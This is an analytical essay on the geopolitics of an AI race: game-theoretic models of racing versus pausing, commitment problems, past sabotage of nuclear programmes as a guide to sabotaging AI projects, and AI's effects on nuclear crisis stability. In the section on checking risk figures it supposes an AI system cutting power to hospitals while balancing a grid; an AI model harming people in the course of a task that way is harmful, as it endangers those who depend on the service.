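In their game, each of two states either races or cooperates by not building. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts its text.) The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both states cooperate, and in the other, both race. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does.

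If a state thinks its rival will cooperate with probability t, cooperating is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Cooperating is better when t is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose. They call being at an adversary's mercy a worst case for a state, yet their table makes it only one point worse than a mutual race. If being at an adversary's mercy were worth −100, t would have to exceed 93%. They also give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. The United States considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke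 and Futerman would answer that the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which make racing worse. They may well be right, but the amount of trust needed then depends on how much worse it is to lose a race than to be in one.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the type of game from the risk of losing control. If neither side builds, nothing happens. If one builds, it gets the payoff for winning unless it loses control, in which case both sides suffer the doom payoff. When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building while the rival holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

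In this model too, if a state's rival is building, the chance of doom is the same whether or not the state joins in, so joining in is always better in that case. Tan's algebra is therefore compatible with an equilibrium in which both sides hold back. The forum post reaches a different conclusion because it also covers what a state would do if its rival weren't building.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a selfish state might want a moratorium. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, or 0 if the winner takes all. A catastrophe harms both states equally, and the harm can be many times the value of winning.

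Racing improves a state's odds. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, a racer beats a pausing rival about 82% of the time. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give three ranges:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, both racing and both pausing are equilibria.
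- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is ahead, the two states stop racing at different levels of potential harm. A leader that would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused will pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of the prize, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between those levels, the leader pauses while the laggard races, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

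Suppose two evenly matched states each consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and a system built by a state that races has a 15% chance of causing one. In Tan's model, each state's best choice is to rush, but in the moratorium model it is to pause, even if the other races. A state that pauses alone in the moratorium model still has an 18% chance of winning, and would then build a safe system. Its pause therefore cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which at these stakes slightly outweighs its lower chance of winning.

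That 18% is hard to defend if "pause" means stopping, because a state that has stopped can't win. With its chance of winning set to zero, the catastrophe again cancels out of the comparison between racing and pausing, and racing is the best reply to a racer however bad the catastrophe would be. A mutual pause could survive this change, but states would have to fear catastrophe more to sustain it. If nobody builds anything and states value that outcome no more than losing, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 5.7. Roussel and colleagues' case for a joint moratorium is therefore stronger than their case for a unilateral one.

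RAND has published two related models. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries can each develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate at the expense of safety. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides exceed the first-mover advantage. Exactly one country always gets the technology, so the model describes a slower race rather than a ban. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage. If the game is played once, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to produce restraint. Root finds that "wonder weapons", repeated play and the chance of preemptive strikes all make matters worse, though accumulating risks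 from misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

| Model | Choices | If both hold back | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploy first or follow | Not compared | A rush to deploy |
| Katzke and Futerman | Race or don't build | Nobody builds; best for both | Both race or both refrain |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Build or pause | Nothing changes | Both build at low risk; either at higher risk |
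| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause for safety | One state builds a safe system | Depends on the cost of catastrophe and the gap between the states |
| Abraham and colleagues | Accelerate or keep to the baseline | One country builds a less risky system | Acceleration, with cooperation more stable at high cost |

The main disagreement is over whether restraint by one state can lead the other to show restraint. If it can, a bigger catastrophe makes restraint more attractive; otherwise, as Tan says, the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant.

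### Promises about future power

States that agree about the danger may still fail to reach a bargain because of the commitment problem. A state that expects to become much weaker can't rely on its rival to keep its promises once the rival is stronger, so the declining state may attack while it still has a chance. James Fearon's 1995 article on rationalist explanations for war is the best-known statement of this idea.

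Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 100 in total, of which 10 can be enjoyed before one of them completes a superintelligent system and 90 afterwards. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything but loses 10 in the war, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40. An equal split would give each of them 50, but once the leading state has its system, nothing obliges it to hand over the other's share. The most it can credibly offer is the whole of the first 10. Since 40 is more than 10, the trailing state attacks before the system is complete.

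This gives the declining state a motive for preventive war, but only if war would do it little enough damage. If the damage to each side exceeded 40 in this example, the declining state would do better to take the 10 and hope. Nuclear weapons may raise the damage that high, unless the state thinks it can keep the fighting limited.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use this reasoning without naming it. Their three risks are losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. They note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and ask whether this could happen again.

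Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it seems unlikely that either would start a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might do the same if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to make war over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely.

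The doubts seem stronger for now, because they describe governments as they are. But the first doubt would weaken as the evidence for superintelligence improved. A government that took the technology seriously enough to sign a treaty might also be willing to attack.

The commitment problem also undermines Tan's proposed windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will share its gains. At p = 0.5 and D = 100, the winner would have to give the loser about 49.5% of the prize to close the suicide region, and a state that had just achieved total dominance would have little reason to do so. Tan also proposes requiring each developer to post collateral of up to twice D, which it would forfeit by deploying a system without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post the full sum and argues that a smaller one would still help, but there is no authority above Washington and Beijing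 to collect it.

Katzke and Futerman likewise doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they rely on inspections, which help because they make restraint visible before the balance of power shifts. Rendall and colleagues mention a more speculative solution, that advanced AI itself might let states make binding commitments.

### What could be checked

There is some evidence about how likely a rival is to deploy regardless of what the other side does. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were racing to superintelligence. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is strange behaviour for a government in such a race. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a moratorium cite the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence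 and more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions, and none of this evidence justifies treating a Chinese deployment as certain. Deployment could become more likely if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was racing.

Inspectors' ability to detect a forbidden project could also be tested. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres, which states could keep separate from their military computers. Trial inspections could show whether that separation works. They acknowledge that it would fail if developers learned to spread training across many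 sites or needed far less hardware.

The risk figures are much harder to check. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. The assumption that a pause reduces the risk to zero has no comparable support. No experiment shows how much a government values world dominance or how bad it considers extinction, so the modellers assume values for D and V. They also treat each country as a single rational player, though Roussel and colleagues note that an American president has to win elections every four years. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause.

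Tan cites 2024 and 2025 as support for the suicide region, since the race sped up while experts were warning of disaster. But governments that didn't believe the warnings would have behaved the same way. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the moratorium paper's authors, treats current investment as a sign that the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

A limited disaster would be a better test, for instance if an AI system cut off power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Tan predicts that such a disaster would change little unless it led governments to impose liability or share the prize. Roussel and colleagues' model implies that it could make a moratorium stable by making loss of control seem worse. To test these predictions against each other, researchers would need evidence that leaders on both sides had become more afraid of losing control,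 and would then need to check whether either side slowed down.

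## What do past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest about sabotage of AI projects?

Since 1942, states have bombed and sabotaged rivals' nuclear plants, and have planned other attacks that they never carried out. They usually feared that a rival's atomic bomb would shift the balance of power against them, and had to decide whether to strike before the rival finished it. MAIM predicts that governments will face the same decision over AI, and that fear of an attack will keep rivals from trying to build superintelligence. Game theorists have to guess what a government would risk to stop such a project, but historians can study what governments have risked to stop a nuclear one.

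### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every wartime and peacetime attack between 1941 and 2000 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They also included cases in which a government had seriously considered an attack, meaning that a leader or cabinet member had authorised force, asked another country to help, or argued for a strike in private. Evidence that a government considered an attack often comes from archives, so the list probably misses plans that secretive governments made and shelved.

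Attacks on nuclear programmes have been rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen since 1941, most of them during wars already under way. The Allies raided a Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied Germany's nuclear project, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) identifies only two peacetime strikes as of January 2012, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

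In peacetime, governments that considered an attack dropped the idea more often than they carried it out. Indira Gandhi approved plans for an Indian raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but the raid never took place. In the 1970s the United States declined a Soviet request to help attack a South African nuclear plant.

Fear of the particular rival was the best predictor of an attack. States were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider it, if they had fought the country before, if it was authoritarian, or if its foreign policy interests differed from theirs. In 2020 other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for past fighting, a coefficient of 2.85 with a standard error of 1.01 (95% range about 0.9 to 4.8). The effect is almost certainly positive, but its size is very uncertain. By contrast, Fuhrmann notes that many measures of how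 easy an attack would be, or how much it might harm the attacker, made no significant difference.

This gives MAIM some support, because it relies on frightened governments being willing to take risks. But with so few attacks, the statistics could easily miss a deterrent effect from those risks. The finding about authoritarian targets is also a problem for MAIM. Every strike Fuhrmann lists against a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, while the leading AI projects are in the United States. Alliances may explain part of the pattern, since the United States would not have bombed the programme of its ally Britain in the 1950s.

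*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models when a state would attack a rival's nuclear programme if it had only imperfect intelligence about the programme's progress. War is destructive and the programme may stall, so the state waits until the bomb seems close. But it may learn nothing for years and come to believe the bomb is close anyway. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance each year of entering its final stage, and spies find no evidence either way. After four years, the chance that it has entered that stage is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A state that attacks then has a 41% chance of starting a war over a programme still in its early stage.

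Bas and Coe checked the model against 219 cases. Attacks were unlikely even when observers thought the bomb was less than four years away. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), the likelihood was about 6% in those cases and 1.9% when observers thought the bomb was further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely when the bomb seemed close.

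Because of the selection effect, these figures leave out any state that never started a nuclear programme for fear of an attack.

### Washington and the Chinese bomb

John F. Kennedy's administration seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) includes a declassified April 1963 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff on how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. The Chiefs preferred joint measures with the Soviet Union and admitted that even open force might not secure China's cooperation. An "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites came up at a White House meeting that June, according to a diary entry in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear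 Facilities* (2014). The passage is missing from the official published record.

Lyndon Johnson inherited these options from Kennedy but was less alarmed. A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes archival research by the political scientist Whitlark, who traces the difference to beliefs leaders held before taking office. Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, while Johnson was more optimistic.

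Officials also had doubts about whether a strike would work. In an April 1964 study, Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that it could miss important facilities, that China could rebuild, and that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the political costs and military risks. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, thinks this study may have been influential. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had written "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But by 15 September, the president's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They were still open to acting with Moscow, but the Soviets weren't interested. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

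China's test suggested that a strike could easily have hit the wrong place. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, largely because they had found a reactor at Baotou. The device instead used highly enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. The analysts knew about that plant but didn't think it could have produced enough.

Washington never turned its plans into a clear threat to bomb China's nuclear programme, so the case can't show whether such a threat would have worked. Earlier American pressure seems to have encouraged China to seek nuclear weapons. Burr stresses the importance of the 1955 Taiwan Strait crisis in Mao Zedong's decision to pursue them. In 1956, Mao told colleagues that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing".

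### What Iraq did after Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iranian aircraft had already bombed the reactor in September 1980, causing minor damage, so Iraq knew the reactor was a target but continued the project.

The Israeli raid caused some delay, because Iraq lost the centrepiece of its programme and France refused to help it again. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, concluded in 2011 that the raid also prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The new programme took a slower and more difficult technical route, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, some facilities survived because the Americans didn't know they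 existed or where they were. International inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq's defeat.

Defenders of the raid can fairly reply that Saddam might have wanted a bomb eventually, and that a working reactor could have helped him get one faster. Syria is a better example for them. After Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, Syria bulldozed the remains, and it is not known to have built another.

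### Iran, from a computer worm to war

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have disabled about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, while sceptics noted that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

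The operation depended on secrecy, so it could not have deterred Iran beforehand. Once the operation was exposed, Iran had good reason to expect more sabotage, but it kept enriching uranium.

Open threats may have worked slightly better. American and Israeli leaders hinted at or threatened military action for years, and Iran still built more enrichment plants. But American intelligence judged in 2007, with "high confidence", that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Fear of attack may have kept Iran from taking the last step towards a bomb, even though it didn't prevent the earlier ones. The timing is only suggestive, and Iran may have had other reasons for halting the programme.

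In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. They also doubted an attack would work. Iran had spread out its nuclear facilities, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild whatever it lost. Israel and Iran fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day conflict. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and struck more nuclear sites.

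The results known outside Iran by early July 2026 fitted the warning rather well. Before the American strikes of June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% needed for a bomb. A year later the uranium's fate was still uncertain because Iran had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. The Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) quoted the agency's admission that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". In July the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told a Russian state outlet that the IAEA believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored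 at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), but his inspectors could not check this.

After three months of the 2026 war, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). The agency couldn't inspect the damage, so it had no good way to measure how far the attacks had set the programme back. Its unchanged assessment therefore doesn't show that the bombs did little damage. This is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters hope that threats of sabotage will lead to inspections, because the actual attacks on Iran led to the loss of inspections.

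### Rivals that can retaliate

China, Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their rivals attacked or considered attacking their programmes. Attacks on nuclear-armed states would be a much better guide to MAIM, but there are hardly any. The only one in Fuhrmann's survey took place during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility, and missed by a wide margin. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, but neither country went ahead.

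Statistical research described by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having a nuclear weapon and drops dramatically once it has one. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, which puts them in the lower-risk group.

Secret sabotage has a somewhat better precedent. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, when North Korea already had nuclear weapons. Many of its missiles failed, but outsiders couldn't tell how many failures were due to sabotage rather than bad engineering. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles later in 2017. A nuclear-armed state may therefore tolerate limited, deniable sabotage, but the case offers little reason to think that it can stop a determined programme.

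MAIM's supporters could answer that leaders would take greater risks to stop a superintelligence than Johnson was willing to take over one more nuclear arsenal. But Kennedy and Johnson disagreed about how worrying the Chinese programme was, even though China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons at the time.

### Reactors and data centres

Outsiders can locate an AI project and still misjudge what it is producing, as with the plant at Lanzhou. A data centre where AI systems are designing their successors may look the same in satellite images as one where they are answering customers' questions.

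Taiwan's chip factories are probably the closest thing AI has to the Norwegian heavy-water plant. Data centres are more like Iran's programme than Iraq's in 1981, since a large developer can spread its work over several sites. A developer that feared sabotage would have good reason to disperse its work further and say less about it, as Iraq did after Osirak.

The biggest difference is that AI models can be copied. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium represent most of the work of making bomb fuel, and the IAEA lost track of them even though nobody can duplicate uranium. A trained AI model also represents a great deal of work, and its owner can make as many copies as it likes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a system learns in training) would take up two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. This is one reason MIRI thinks sabotage would do little more than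 delay a project.

Timing matters even more for sabotage of AI projects than it did for nuclear programmes, because developers can copy a model. Neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of a bomb when Israel struck, and each depended on one main facility, which is partly why a single raid could achieve something. Yet states tend to wait, because an early attack looks like aggression and may prove unnecessary. An early attack on an AI project would hit what most of the world regards as an ordinary business, but if the government waited, the developer might already have copied the model. To get the most from sabotage, a government would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival while the evidence of danger was still weak.

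## Do faster machines and better surveillance make crises less stable?

A government considering sabotaging an AI project can usually wait to gather more evidence. In a crisis between nuclear powers, waiting is riskier because the rival may strike first. Many analysts expect AI to add to this pressure by helping each side find the other's weapons and leaving leaders less time to think. Others think the danger is exaggerated, or that AI could give leaders more time.

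### Striking first out of fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both want peace could frighten each other into a war. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

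Some invented numbers show how much fear it takes to cause an attack. Suppose a nuclear-armed state values peace at 0, being struck first at −100 and striking first at −20, since its rival would have some weapons left to fire back. If the state thinks its rival will attack with probability p, waiting is worth −100p. Striking first is better once 100p exceeds 20, so the state attacks if it puts the chance of being attacked above 20%. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". It equals

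(peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first)

The critical risk depends heavily on how many of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike:

| Rival's forces after a first strike | Value of striking first | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly intact | −90 | 90% |
| Badly damaged | −20 | 20% |
| Almost all destroyed | −5 | 5% |

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, pointed out that any warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signs of an attack. A state with a critical risk of 5% might rationally strike in response to one of them, but at 90% it would wait unless it was almost certain of an attack. Ellsberg therefore favoured weapons that are hard to destroy but don't make a surprise attack much easier, such as missiles on submarines.

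By the same reasoning, extra weapons can make their owner less safe. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A surprise attack would destroy these missiles, so they would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. If the value of being struck first fell from −100 to −200, the Soviet critical risk would drop from 20% to 10%. An AI system that helped a state find its rival's missiles but did not protect the state's own would have much the same effect.

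Schelling asked whether small fears could build on each other until they caused a war. In his simplest model they can't. Fear either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain. Suppose each side knows there is some chance that the other will attack through madness or by accident, and each has a critical risk of 20%, above which it would strike first. If the chance is 15% on both sides, neither attacks deliberately. Each can see that the other has no reason to, so the risk stays at 15%. If the chance is 25% on one side, the other strikes in self-defence. The first side foresees this and attacks too, so war is certain.

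Imperfect warning systems change this result. A state can set its system to respond to weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer real attacks but reacts to more false alarms. This makes sense when the danger seems to rise, but it also increases the chance of a mistaken attack on the rival, who then has reason to respond to weaker evidence too.

Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2% plus half the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. Both settle at 4%, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If each side adds nine-tenths of that chance instead of half, both settle at 20%, the critical risk in the first example. If each adds all of it, both chances keep rising. Arms levels in Richardson's model of an arms race grow without limit under a similar condition, but a cycle of reactions can take hours or minutes with a warning system instead of years.

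Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because each side's sensitivity depends on how it will interpret the evidence in an emergency, and a rival can't learn that by inspecting the equipment. AI would make enforcement harder if a few lines of software determined what counts as an attack. Schelling suggested more visible measures, such as building forces incapable of surprise attack. He also thought a rich state might be wise to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system.

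### Can AI find missiles and submarines?

Mobile missiles and submarines survive mainly because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI is taking away this protection. Together with drones, satellites, computer vision and hacked phones, AI can track and destroy moving targets that nobody could reliably follow until recently. Bracken compares this tracking to the apps that American drivers install in exchange for a discount on car insurance. An insurer can learn a customer's habits from the phone's location and speed well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

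The comparison illustrates well what AI can do with plentiful data. But drivers install the app voluntarily, while submarine crews do all they can to hide their position.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, takes the fear seriously but doubts that AI will make these forces easy to destroy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI might help find them. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence. Sensors placed in advance in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

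Horowitz replies that an attacker who can locate a mobile launcher must still track every launcher across a large country at the same time, send the positions to its own forces and hit the targets before they move. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead explodes 20 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of some 560 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 20 for one launcher. If the delay were only 5 minutes, the area would shrink to about 35 square kilometres, and two or three warheads might be enough.

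AI can shorten the part of that delay that analysts spend studying images, but it can't do much about a missile's flight time. An attacker could compensate for the flight time by steering its missiles after launch, or avoid most of it by keeping armed drones above the launchers. Horowitz thinks such plans require a lot of confidence in uncertain technology, especially if the other side is hiding its weapons.

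Submarines are even harder to find. An underwater drone has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but it is too small to carry much power, and signals travel poorly through water. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would require a huge number of sensors. Horowitz says building these sensors would take advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. He concedes that the danger will grow if all these technologies improve faster than most experts expect. This concession matters because AI could also speed up research on batteries and electronics.

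An attacker also has to destroy nearly all of its opponent's launchers. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all of them only 37% of the time (0.99^100). It would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher to destroy them all 90% of the time. Against a country with only 12 launchers, an attacker with a 99% chance against each would destroy them all 89% of the time. Better surveillance therefore threatens small nuclear powers much more than large ones.

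Given these replies, a fully disarming strike looks very difficult, but the critical risk can fall even if some weapons survive. If better surveillance raised the value of striking first from −90 to −60, retaliation would still be catastrophic, but the critical risk would fall from 90% to 60%. A larger arsenal gives some protection against this too, because if enough weapons survive to destroy the attacker's main cities, losing the rest does little to reduce the damage from retaliation.

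### Less time to decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and decide how to respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons will cut this to less than 10 minutes. AI-assisted navigation helps these weapons steer around sensors and defences, so the target country detects them later. The weapons themselves aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

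AI can also speed up the conventional fighting that comes before a nuclear decision. Horowitz describes a fear that a country might lose a conventional war, or its leaders might be killed, before anyone could make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons. A government with this fear might adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive. It might also authorize commanders in advance to fire without further orders, or even automate the launch. Each measure makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidental war.

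People also tend to decide badly when hurried. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first few days, and officials later dropped them. With only minutes to decide, they might have acted on one of their first ideas.

Horowitz points out that military planners have always known they might suddenly lose a conventional war. Their nuclear plans already allow for stressful decisions with little time, so faster fighting may not change much. This argument is less persuasive if a state uses the same command network for nuclear and conventional forces, because an attack on that network meant to win a conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear one.

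Leaders feel pressure to decide quickly mostly because they fear losing their weapons, or the people who can order their use. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that didn't have to be launched as soon as there was warning of an attack. A president who knows that submarines will survive an attack can wait until the first explosion, or for days afterwards, even with only five minutes' warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends that nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would give leaders more time no matter how fast their rivals' missiles or computers become.

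### Faster warnings

AI could give leaders more time to decide by recognising an attack sooner. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to detect and confirm the launch, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 2 minutes, they have 28. If sensors pick up a manoeuvring weapon only 8 minutes before impact, cutting the analysis from 5 minutes to 1 would give leaders 7 minutes instead of 3. Horowitz thinks the extra time could make a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

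Leaders benefit from the extra minutes only if they can trust the analysis. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones. Horowitz warns that this raises the risk of errors and that an enemy might hack or deceive the system. Officials would be no better off if they had to spend the extra minutes checking the analysis.

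A more accurate warning system may not make a crisis safer. Schelling cautioned that improvements in warning are "not in all cases stabilizing", because they can lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms. A more accurate system can also make a crisis more dangerous simply because leaders are more willing to believe its alarms. Suppose a state has a critical risk of 20%, and its warning system always detects preparations for a real attack but sometimes gives a false alarm. After an alarm, the state estimates the probability of a real attack and strikes first if that probability exceeds 20%.

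| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after an alarm | Response | Chance of a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | Wait | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | Strike | about 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | Strike | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% | Strike | about 1% |

In the calmer situation, a better system raises the chance of a mistaken strike from zero to about 1%, because the state no longer ignores alarms. In the tenser one, it lowers that chance from 9.5% to about 1%, because the state would act on an alarm from either system. If the state's critical risk were 90%, it would wait in all four cases. Survivable forces are therefore a more dependable safeguard than better warning, though a state could have both.

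### Flash wars

Scharre's worry about an "arms race in speed" leads to the idea of a "flash war", in which the two sides' machines fight so fast that people lose control of the escalation. Defense One (2015) used the term in an article on autonomous weapons, by analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive down share prices within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the losses at about $1 trillion, though prices regained much of that the same day.

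Defense One also compared a flash war to a price war between sellers on Amazon. Suppose one seller's program always charges 30% more than its rival, and the rival's program always charges 1% less than the first. Each round multiplies both prices by about 1.29, so a $50 book will cost more than $1 million after 40 rounds. Neither seller wants this result, even though both programs are working as designed. Two military systems could behave similarly if each answered every hostile act with a slightly stronger one. According to the article, the danger is greatest in cyberspace, where a computer that detected an attack could trace it and strike back before anyone had looked at the evidence.

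After the crash, stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. Scharre pointed out in a 2018 CNAS article that battlefields have nothing like them. Nobody can halt two armies at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders. Each state could build a pause into its own systems, but it would have to worry that its rival would keep firing. The Arms Control Association proposes that nuclear powers discuss "firebreaks", which would block automated actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These seem more practical than a general pause, since a state could keep its machines away from an enemy's nuclear forces while still defending itself.

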